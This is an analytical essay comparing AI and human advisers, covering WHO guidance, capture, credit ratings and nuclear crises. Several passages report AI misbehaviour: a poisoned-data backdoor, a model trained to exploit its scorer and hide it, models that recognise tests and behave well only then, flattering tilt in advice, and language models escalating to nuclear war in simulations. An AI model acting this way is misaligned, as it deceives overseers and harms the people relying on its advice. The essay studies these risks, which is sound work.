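Human institutions can be much slower than OpenAI to withdraw bad advice. On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as a "fact" on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It told people to keep a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands. If the virus also travelled across rooms in tiny floating particles, people needed ventilation and better masks too.

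Scientists who study airborne particles objected within days. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*. The WHO replied that it could not rule out airborne transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it changed its public advice to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling particles that carry it, but it did not use the word "airborne" there until December 23, 2021. Dyani Lewis (2022) describes these events in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*.

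Jimenez and colleagues (2022) trace the resistance to Charles Chapin, an American public health official who argued in 1910 that diseases spread mainly through contact and sprayed droplets, and rarely through the air. Chapin was reacting against an older belief in disease-carrying vapours and wanted people to concentrate on hygiene. His view became the default, so later researchers had to provide much stronger evidence for airborne transmission than for droplet transmission.

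Some of the 21-month delay was unavoidable, because the evidence was much weaker in March 2020 than a year later. But the WHO could have admitted uncertainty instead of presenting its claim as fact. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist until 2022, later said the WHO should have acknowledged airborne transmission much earlier. Nobody can say with confidence how many infections better advice would have prevented.

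The mistake also did not spread everywhere. In March 2020, Japanese government advisers were already warning people to avoid poorly ventilated closed spaces, crowds and close conversation. Countries with their own experts could depart from the WHO's advice, and others could learn from the results.

Comparing OpenAI's five days with the WHO's 21 months is not a fair test of AI against people, because the mistakes were so different. The WHO could also have corrected its website in an afternoon, but its experts did not agree that there was anything to correct. An AI that told people in April 2020 that Covid-19 was not airborne would have been repeating the leading authority, and a developer who checked its answers against official guidance would have marked them correct.

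How long a mistake takes to correct depends on how quickly people notice a possible fault, agree that it is one, and deliver the fix. AI makes the last step much faster. It may also make faults easier to notice, since a company can search millions of conversations for signs of trouble, while a medical association rarely sees what its members tell patients. AI does much less to settle scientific disputes over whether something is a fault, unless the system can weigh the evidence better than the experts do.

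When a mistake goes unnoticed for a long time, AI's scale makes the result worse. If the faulty update in the invented example had gone unnoticed for a year, it would have caused 146 million bad decisions, and restoring the old version in an hour instead of a day would have made almost no difference. Even a fault that spoiled only one decision in 10,000 could cause more bad decisions than the mistaken guideline, at 2,000 a day, or 7.3 million in ten years.

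### When a quick correction comes too late

A fault can do its damage before anyone can react. On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the repair, and staff had to restart them by hand. Airlines and hospitals took days to recover. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. Although this was a software failure rather than bad advice, it shows that withdrawing an update quickly can achieve little once it has spread widely.

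Bad advice can also outlast the system that gave it. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that AI agents increasingly store information from one session and use it in later ones, so a false statement can return as established fact. An official may also paste a doubtful answer into a briefing without mentioning the doubt. Restoring an earlier version of the model does not correct the agent's memory or the briefing. Human errors persist in textbooks and old files too, but people usually produce them more slowly.

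The danger grows when AI acts on its own advice. A person who receives bad advice has a chance to reject it before acting, but Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a small misunderstanding by an AI agent can change records or permissions, or start a process that nobody can stop. They want an independent check before any high-risk action, where a delay would be most useful.

Some decisions cannot be reversed, however soon the adviser admits the mistake. Correcting the advice the next morning helps the next patient, but not one who has already had the wrong kidney removed. For such decisions, the number of people who act before the correction matters more than how quickly everyone else can stop.

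Developers can reduce that number by releasing updates gradually. If the developer in the invented example had first given the faulty update to 1% of users for four days and then withdrawn it, the update would have caused 16,000 bad decisions instead of 1.6 million. But this works only if the fault becomes visible during the trial, and OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o looked like a success. An AI that gave people slightly bad advice about their pensions could pass a year-long trial, because most of them would not discover the loss until they retired.

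## Capture, hidden aims and the chance of detecting them

Bad pension advice can be accidental, like the flattery OpenAI trained into GPT-4o, but it can also come from capture or a hidden aim. Whether a human or an AI adviser is safer in this respect depends on how easily an interested party can skew the advice and how likely anyone is to notice.

### Industries and their regulators

The best-known account of how industries influence officials is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mainly benefits them. An airline gains millions from a rule that keeps out competitors, while each passenger loses a few dollars and has little reason to learn why. The airlines therefore lobby harder than the passengers. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline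 start since the board was created in 1938.

He also looked at the weight limits that US states imposed on lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because lorries competed with them for freight. As his theory predicted, limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries and where railways mostly carried goods over distances too long for lorries to compete.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars diagnose capture too readily. They think a researcher should first set out what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the move. Many studies show only that an industry gained. Carpenter had already argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a drug regulator with no favourites could still appear to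 favour established companies. Patients press hardest for the first drug against a disease, so later rivals wait longer for approval. Stigler's own example, the airlines, also became evidence against him in 1978, when Congress began to deregulate them although most of the big ones objected.

Industries sometimes distort official advice, but nobody knows how often. Specialists with decades of public records still disagree about which agencies are captured, and a minister who has to act on an agency's advice this week has little chance of finding out whether that agency is.

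### Who paid for the credit ratings

Credit ratings are easier to judge, because borrowers eventually repay or fail to. A rating agency advises investors on how likely borrowers are to repay, but the seller of the bond usually pays for the rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated that highly in 2006.

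Some of this was honest error, since many people with no stake in the ratings also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. But there is good evidence that the fees mattered. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that both agencies gave to the same bonds in the 1970s. Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, and then the gap disappeared.

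Griffin and Tang (2012) found signs of something similar in credit ratings from before the crash. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, they compared the ratings of 916 complex debt securities with the output of a leading agency's own model. The agency had often adjusted the model's result upwards, and the securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The researchers could check the agency's judgment against the model, but investors could not do so when they bought the securities.

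### Sixteen years inside an intelligence agency

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became the agency's senior Cuba analyst. She memorised secret documents and typed them up at home. In 1994 she passed a lie detector test. In 1996 a colleague told a security official that he suspected Cuban influence over her, but she admitted nothing in an interview and the official filed the matter away. He remembered the case four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after about 16 years at the agency.

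Montes could slant advice as well as steal secrets. In the late 1990s she contributed to a Pentagon assessment that Cuba posed little military threat. The assessment may still have been correct, because Cuba's forces had shrunk after Soviet aid ended, and analysts with no connection to Havana agreed with it. Even after her exposure, officials could not easily separate her honest judgments from the ones she had slanted.

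Her colleagues were no more gullible than most people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined more than 200 papers, covering about 24,000 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, and professionals such as police officers did no better than other people.

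This level of skill is almost useless for finding a rare dishonest adviser. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 advisers are dishonest and someone with this skill interviews all 1,000. The interviewer will suspect about nine of the dishonest advisers and about 382 of the honest ones, so a suspect is only slightly more likely than anyone else to be dishonest.

Most of these experiments used minor lies and gave the judges no facts to check. People outside the laboratory have more evidence. *How People Really Detect Lies* (Park, Levine and colleagues, 2002) asked students about lies they had uncovered. The students had mostly relied on information from other people, physical evidence or confessions, often long after the lie. The FBI caught Montes in much the same way. Institutions that want to catch dishonest advisers therefore need records and informants more than good interviewers.

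### Who can bend an AI's advice

Changing an AI's advice can take one person a few minutes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt that Elon Musk's company xAI used for its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review, but it did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require further review of changes and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

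Users noticed the edit to Grok within hours, while Montes went undetected for 16 years. But the comparison makes AI manipulation look easier to detect than it is, because only discovered cases have a detection time, and clumsy ones are the easiest to discover. If the edit had made Grok only slightly more sympathetic to one side, and only on questions about South African land law, it might have lasted much longer.

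Outsiders may be able to corrupt a model without help from anyone inside the company. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that adding about 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million parameters and in models with 13 billion, although the larger ones learned from far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Making a leading model subtly favour one arms manufacturer would probably be harder, but the attack shows that a foreign state could try without bribing an employee.

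Governments can also influence developers openly. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes US guidance that forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rule could reduce bias, but whoever enforces it decides which judgments count as partisan.

Even without outside interference, an AI may tilt its advice towards what the user wants to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. If a voter hopes that a tax cut will pay for itself, this objective gives the AI a reason to tilt its answer towards yes. A voter who doesn't know about the tilt mistakes the AI's agreement for evidence that the tax cut will pay for itself. A voter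 who does know can discount the tilt but still learns less, because the AI's answers vary less with the facts.

The tilt matters most when people's hopes and beliefs differ. If the voter hopes the tax cut will pay for itself but correctly doubts it, a flattering answer can remove the doubt. Better-informed users get less tilted advice in the model. Egorov and Sonin do not measure how strongly real systems tilt their advice. Human advisers who want to keep a client have the same incentive to tilt theirs.

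Recognising that an AI is biased may not protect people from its influence. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which about half of those who talked to a politically biased model later identified it as biased, but they were influenced as much as those who did not. The biased models persuaded mainly through how they framed the issues, which people cannot check the way they might check a false statistic.

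### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has argued in court that a developer's influence over its own model is a security risk. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A federal appeals court upheld it two to one on September 25, noting that restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

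Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the earlier hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

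The majority described the risk that Claude would refuse a task at a bad moment. The court did not accuse Anthropic of secretly slanting Claude's advice, but a company that can make its model refuse tasks can also build in a preference. An officer will notice immediately if Claude refuses to plan a strike, but may never notice if it consistently rates one supplier's drones slightly too high.

The ruling is weak evidence of how likely any of this is, because the majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

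A government can also be the outside party that distorts an adviser's advice. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so other developers now have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

### How many people it takes

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand would secretly bend advice for an outside party. A minister who follows the majority of nine independent experts gets corrupt advice only if at least five are corrupt, and the chance of that is negligible. If she instead consults an AI whose instructions any of 50 employees can change alone, the chance that at least one of the 50 is corrupt is about 5%.

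Requiring a second employee to approve every change cuts that to about 0.1%, even if a corrupt employee can choose the approver. This safeguard takes little extra work and is effective as long as nobody can bypass it. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but whoever edited Grok's instructions bypassed it.

Relying on the nine experts is much less safe when one party can influence them all. The rating agencies depended on fees from bond issuers, so the issuers did not have to corrupt individual analysts. In practice, a government may have only one senior analyst on Cuba, in which case corrupting that one person is enough.

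An AI company's owner may not need to corrupt anyone to distort the AI's advice, because the owner can order the change and few employees would be in a position to refuse. The change can affect every ministry that uses the AI, whereas Ana Montes, the US intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, could distort the advice on only one country. Human advisers are usually safer in this respect.

### Asking the same adviser twice

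AI is arguably easier to check than a human expert because investigators can test it in ways no one could have tested Montes. A copy of an AI can answer the same question a thousand times without remembering the earlier answers. Investigators can change one fact to see whether the advice changes, and can keep a complete log.

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compared two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers about 5,000 invented résumés, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. Those with "white" names got about 50% more calls. The study took months of covert work, and it could show that employers discriminated on average but not which ones did.

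In the second, he and other researchers examined an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They could run it on as many records as they liked. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted future medical costs and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from about 18% to 47%. The researchers soon built a version with much less bias, while there is no equally quick way to correct thousands of employers.

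Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020) generalise this argument in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*. Building an algorithm requires someone to specify what it should predict and which data it should use, so investigators can examine both choices. A manager who rejected an applicant may not know the real reason and can always give a respectable one. They say detection depends on laws that require organisations to keep the data and let investigators use it.

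Researchers already test AI advice in this way. APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre at Stanford, describes how Hall and Miyazaki created 36,300 imaginary Japanese voters, varying their gender, region and views on 12 issues. They then asked five models which party each voter should support in the February 2026 election. Egorov and Sonin suggest a similar test for flattery. An investigator independently varies what the user hopes for and what the user already believes, and can then work out how far the AI's answers depend on the facts, without having to change the facts themselves.

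Journalists have also rerun questions to look for an owner's influence. The New York Times (2025) put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. The newspaper could run this test because xAI had begun publishing the instructions after the May incident. A change hidden in the training data would have been much harder to trace.

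One experiment suggests that access makes a large difference to whether people can find a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The experiment used a single model from 2025, and the teams knew that something might be wrong with it, so the result is weak evidence of how often such investigations would succeed in general. But most governments that buy AI advice have the same access as the fourth team.

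Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, points out that a log assembled afterwards records what a system did but may not show how it reached its decision. He proposes a design that records each step of reasoning as it happens and suspends doubtful cases until a human reviews them. In his test on 11 medical insurance appeals, this design sent both of its wrong answers to a human, while two ordinary designs each made five or six mistakes without flagging them. The test was small and Seck was evaluating his own system, so the result is only weak evidence that the approach could work.

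### When the adviser recognises the test

The hospital algorithm could not detect that it was being studied, but a more capable adviser might be able to, and might behave well until the test is over.

Engineers have deliberately built machines that behave differently when tested. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed each time. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

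The value of a clean test result depends on how many misaligned AIs the test would catch. If *p* is the probability beforehand that an AI is misaligned, and the test catches a share *d* of misaligned AIs and never accuses an honest one, then

*chance that an AI is misaligned after passing = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

With *p* at 25%, this gives:

| Share of misaligned AIs the test catches | Chance that an AI which passes is misaligned |
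|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 3% |

In the earlier example, the AI was a safer choice than a human adviser who is right 80% of the time only if α was above 0.875. Reaching that threshold would require the test to catch at least 57% of misaligned AIs. Repeating a weak test helps only if the AI sometimes fails to recognise that it is being tested. If each trial independently has a 10% chance of catching the AI, ten trials have a 65% chance of catching it at least once.

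Nobody knows the value of *d* for today's models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to score well.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI developer Anthropic judges severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely", partly because of its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. It also rates the risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment as low. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

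Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In March, METR (2026) had warned in a review of an earlier Anthropic report that models' ability to recognise tests might weaken the results.

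Today's low risk is a poor reason to rely on future AI advisers, because it reflects current systems' limited ability and will rise as AI becomes more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier systems are becoming harder to oversee.

Human advisers also recognise tests. Montes knew she was taking a lie detector test and passed it. Investigators can at least examine an AI's internal workings and put it in thousands of invented situations, some of which it may take for real. AI therefore seems easier to check than a human for the cruder kinds of capture, such as an owner tuning it to recommend a business partner's products, but there is no good evidence yet that this is true of aims it is actively hiding.

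### Who is allowed to look

A developer can inspect its AI much more closely than anyone else can, but it may also be the one slanting the advice. Outside evaluators could solve this problem if they saw enough. Jurkovic and colleagues, however, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

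Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This time METR had much greater access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. A reader therefore has to trust METR, much as Hardwig's layperson has to trust one expert's opinion of another. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR would lose its reputation if it covered for a developer.

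Companies can also fail to run easy checks that require no new science, such as confirming that a safety filter is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

### AI summaries in asylum cases

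Britain's Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases, both based on GPT-4o. One summarises applicants' interviews for the officials who decide their claims, and the other answers officials' questions about conditions and policy for particular countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but its findings come from ministers' answers to Parliament, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests.

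Officials had good reason to check more. In the Home Office's own trial, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete and were removed from the trial. Open Rights Group reports that spot checks since then have found a higher error rate. The Home Office has not published the instructions that govern the summaries. Applicants are the people most likely to spot a mistake, but the department does not tell them that an AI has summarised their interviews, so they do not know to look for errors.

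Even a 0.3% sample can give a rough estimate of the tool's error rate. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries (an invented figure), specialists would have checked 60. If 9% of all summaries were flawed, about five of those 60 would be. But about 1,800 flawed summaries would have gone to officials, and the specialists would have caught only those five. A narrower fault could go undetected. If the tool consistently distorted interviews with people from one country, who made up 1% of applicants, there would be a 55% chance that none of their summaries was among the 60.

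The human baseline is also poor. When the Home Office sampled its asylum decisions for 2023/24, before it introduced either tool across the service, only 52% met its own quality standard. The officials' 48% failure rate is not directly comparable with the AI's 9%. A decision can fall short of the standard because the official explained it badly, even if the outcome was right, while a summary that leaves out an applicant's account of torture could lead to the wrong outcome. The tools also do not replace the officials, so an official who would have made a poor decision from the full interview may now make one from a faulty summary of it.

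Officials could catch many errors by reading the transcript alongside the summary, but then the summary would save them little time. Applicants can appeal against a refusal, and tribunals have recently upheld nearly half of the appeals they decided. An appeal can correct a mistake made by either a person or an AI, as long as the applicant or a lawyer discovers it.

The Home Office could test the tool far more thoroughly than it could test its officials. It could write a few hundred interviews, list the important facts in each, run them through the tool each time the supplier changed the model, and count the facts missing from the summaries. It could then change only the applicant's nationality and compare the summaries. Open Rights Group found no quality assurance for the summaries and no plans for an independent audit.

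## When a mistake cannot be undone

An asylum applicant who loses her case because of a faulty summary can appeal, but nobody could reverse an existential catastrophe. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's blog post, describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of all people and one that kills everyone. The first would be far worse than anything in history, but the survivors could probably rebuild civilisation.

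Most remedies for bad advice work only if people survive to correct the mistake. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users because users complained, and the WHO changed its position on airborne infection after scientists had argued with it for months. An existential catastrophe would leave no second chance. There is also no record of past cases to grade advisers against, as there is for storms or elections.

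Averages of past results also become misleading when a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose an AI's medical advice saves 10,000 lives a year, but relying on the AI adds a 0.01% chance each year of killing all eight billion people. That risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, 80 times the number of lives saved. Yet there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe would not happen in the first century, and until it did, people would see only the lives saved.

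### How much new risk would be worth accepting

Let *h* be the chance of an existential catastrophe over some period if people rely on human advice. AI advice removes a share *r* of that risk, but dependence on AI creates a new risk, *a*. If the two dangers are independent, humanity has to escape both, so

*risk with AI advice = 1 − (1 − (1 − r)h)(1 − a)*

This is lower than *h* if

*a < rh / (1 − (1 − r)h)*

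For small risks the right-hand side is close to *rh*, so the new risk must be smaller than the old risk it replaces. If *h* is 7% and AI advice removes half of it, *a* must stay below about 3.6%. The limit is slightly above 3.5% because the new danger adds no risk in cases where the remaining old danger would destroy humanity anyway.

The 7% comes from Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for the century, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). That total includes a risk of about one in ten from AI whose aims conflict with humanity's, and subtracting it leaves about 7%. Using the whole one in six for *h* while also including misaligned AI in *a* would count the same danger twice. This would raise the limit on *a* to about 9% and make AI advice look much safer than it should.

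That subtraction is crude because Ord's one in ten does not separate the danger of depending on AI advisers from other dangers of AI. Even if every government took only human advice, a company could still build an AI that escaped its control. That part of the risk belongs in *h*, and good advice might reduce it, as Finnveden hopes.

The 7% may also be far too high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls estimates like Ord's "pessimistically high", and adds that participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% per century. But according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, which would make it 1% per century or less. The limit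 on *a* falls almost in proportion:

| Risk per century under human advice (*h*) | Limit on *a* if AI removes 10% of it | If AI removes 50% | If AI removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.75% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

So people who think humanity is already fairly safe should be harder to persuade to depend on AI, unless they think *a* is small for the same reasons. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives one reason that could apply to both *h* and *a*. When people rank many uncertain estimates and concentrate on the highest, they tend to pick those that random error has inflated. This effect could explain why dependence on AI ranks among the top dangers. If *h* and *a* are both ten times too high, correcting them hardly changes the comparison.

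Nobody has measured *r* either. The best AI forecasters roughly match superforecasters, which suggests that AI could improve on the advice most governments get, but this is little evidence of how many catastrophes better advice would prevent.

The risks being compared must also cover the same period. A 1% risk from dependence that recurs every decade adds up to almost 10% over a century, well above 3.6%. If instead the danger came only once, at the handover, and AI advice kept working for 500 years, halving the risk in each century, humanity would come out ahead with an *a* of up to about 17%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period, and against ignoring the background risk that remains whatever people do.

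Waiting is another option. If the 7% is spread evenly over the century, delaying dependence on AI by ten years forgoes a reduction in risk of about 0.36 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if ten more years of research lowered *a* by more than that. But many people who want good AI advice within the next few years believe the most dangerous decisions of the century will fall in that decade, and if they are right, waiting would be a mistake.

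### The generals' advice in October 1962

Nuclear crises are the closest thing to a record of human advice at such stakes, although most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war itself at only about one in a thousand this century. But he thinks great-power wars contribute more than a percentage point of existential risk in total, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

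In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On October 19, President Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, and secretly recorded the conversation. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains the transcript. The chiefs had agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning, though they disagreed about invading. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, said a blockade would lead "right into war". He expected no Soviet reprisal for an attack if the United States made clear that it would fight for Berlin.

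Kennedy doubted this. He thought the Soviet government would have to respond if he killed a lot of Russians. He believed that if it seized Berlin in return, his only remaining option would be to fire nuclear weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes and an invasion again on October 27, hours before the US and Soviet governments reached a settlement. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the chiefs did not know Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo. US intelligence never identified these weapons. On November 2, the chiefs' chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy that an invasion would cause about 18,500 American casualties in its first ten days if nobody used nuclear weapons. If somebody did, Taylor said, there was "no experience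 factor" from which to estimate the losses, and US forces would respond with "overwhelming nuclear force".

So experienced advisers, acting in good faith, agreed on a course that could have started a nuclear war. Their agreement was weak evidence because they were all missing the same fact. An AI that read the same intelligence reports would have missed it too, though it might have taken the possibility more seriously. But Kennedy didn't follow the chiefs' advice, and nobody knows whether Soviet officers would have used the weapons.

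Kennedy's blockade was also more dangerous than he realised. American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain thought he was under attack and came very close to firing the torpedo, according to the National Security Archive. The good outcome does not show how safe Kennedy's choice was.

Fortunately, Kennedy did not depend on the chiefs. He had several days, could hear other advisers, and had questioned the Soviet foreign minister himself the evening before the October 19 meeting. History News Network describes that meeting as a chance to reveal his decision, not to consult, although in the transcript he asks for the chiefs' views. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* record that other advisers split into two teams that day to prepare the cases for a blockade and an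 attack. The attack team included the president's brother Robert and several senior civilians, so support for bombing was not confined to generals. When Robert Kennedy warned that a surprise attack would look like another Pearl Harbor, the chiefs agreed they could accept a day's delay to inform allies.

A president today could have two AI systems argue opposite sides within minutes. That would help uncover objections that someone could find by thinking harder, but if both systems were copies of one model, they would probably share any mistaken assumption about what the other government would do.

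### A false alarm in 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had expected a real attack to be massive, but his monitors showed only five missiles, and ground radar had found nothing. Russia Matters explains that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Chatham House adds that Petrov trusted his "gut feeling" and knew from experience that the warning system was patchy.

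Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which is probably an exaggeration. At least three levels of command stood between him and any decision, and Soviet plans called for retaliation after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not for a launch based on a satellite warning. If his superiors had believed the alarm, the worst result would probably have been a preliminary command that readied the forces to receive a launch order. That would still have been dangerous at a time of high tension.

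Petrov's advice was right because he used evidence that the computer did not use. The incident is a good argument for putting a person with separate information between an automatic warning and a decision. It is a weaker argument against modern AI, which could be given the radar data and might also flag a five-missile attack as unusual. It also does not show how a typical officer would have behaved, since another officer might have reported the alarm as real.

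No crisis between nuclear powers has yet ended in nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence that human judgment is reliable. If there have been ten serious crises, and human decisions gave each a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 90%. If the risk was 10% each time, that chance was still 35%. The record so far is therefore only about two and a half times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

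The problem is worse for existential catastrophes, because nobody would be left to study a record that included one. The same problem will apply to AI advisers, whose supporters will be able to point to a clean record after fifty years without a catastrophe, as supporters of human judgment can now.

### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations can provide the missing cases, if models behave in them as they would in a real crisis. An early test, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models. The scenario was a confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first round, players set rules for using force, including the use of a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese sailors. Across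 the two rounds, they could choose among 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. But when the instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

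Each model also had to simulate a team's discussion, and the simulated officials rarely disagreed. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. A leader who used such a model to hear a range of opinions would have heard the same opinion repeatedly. However, these models are now very old, and a model that matches the experts can still be wrong, as the chiefs' advice in 1962 shows.

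*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, two players repeatedly assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less severe action, and a random "accident" built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

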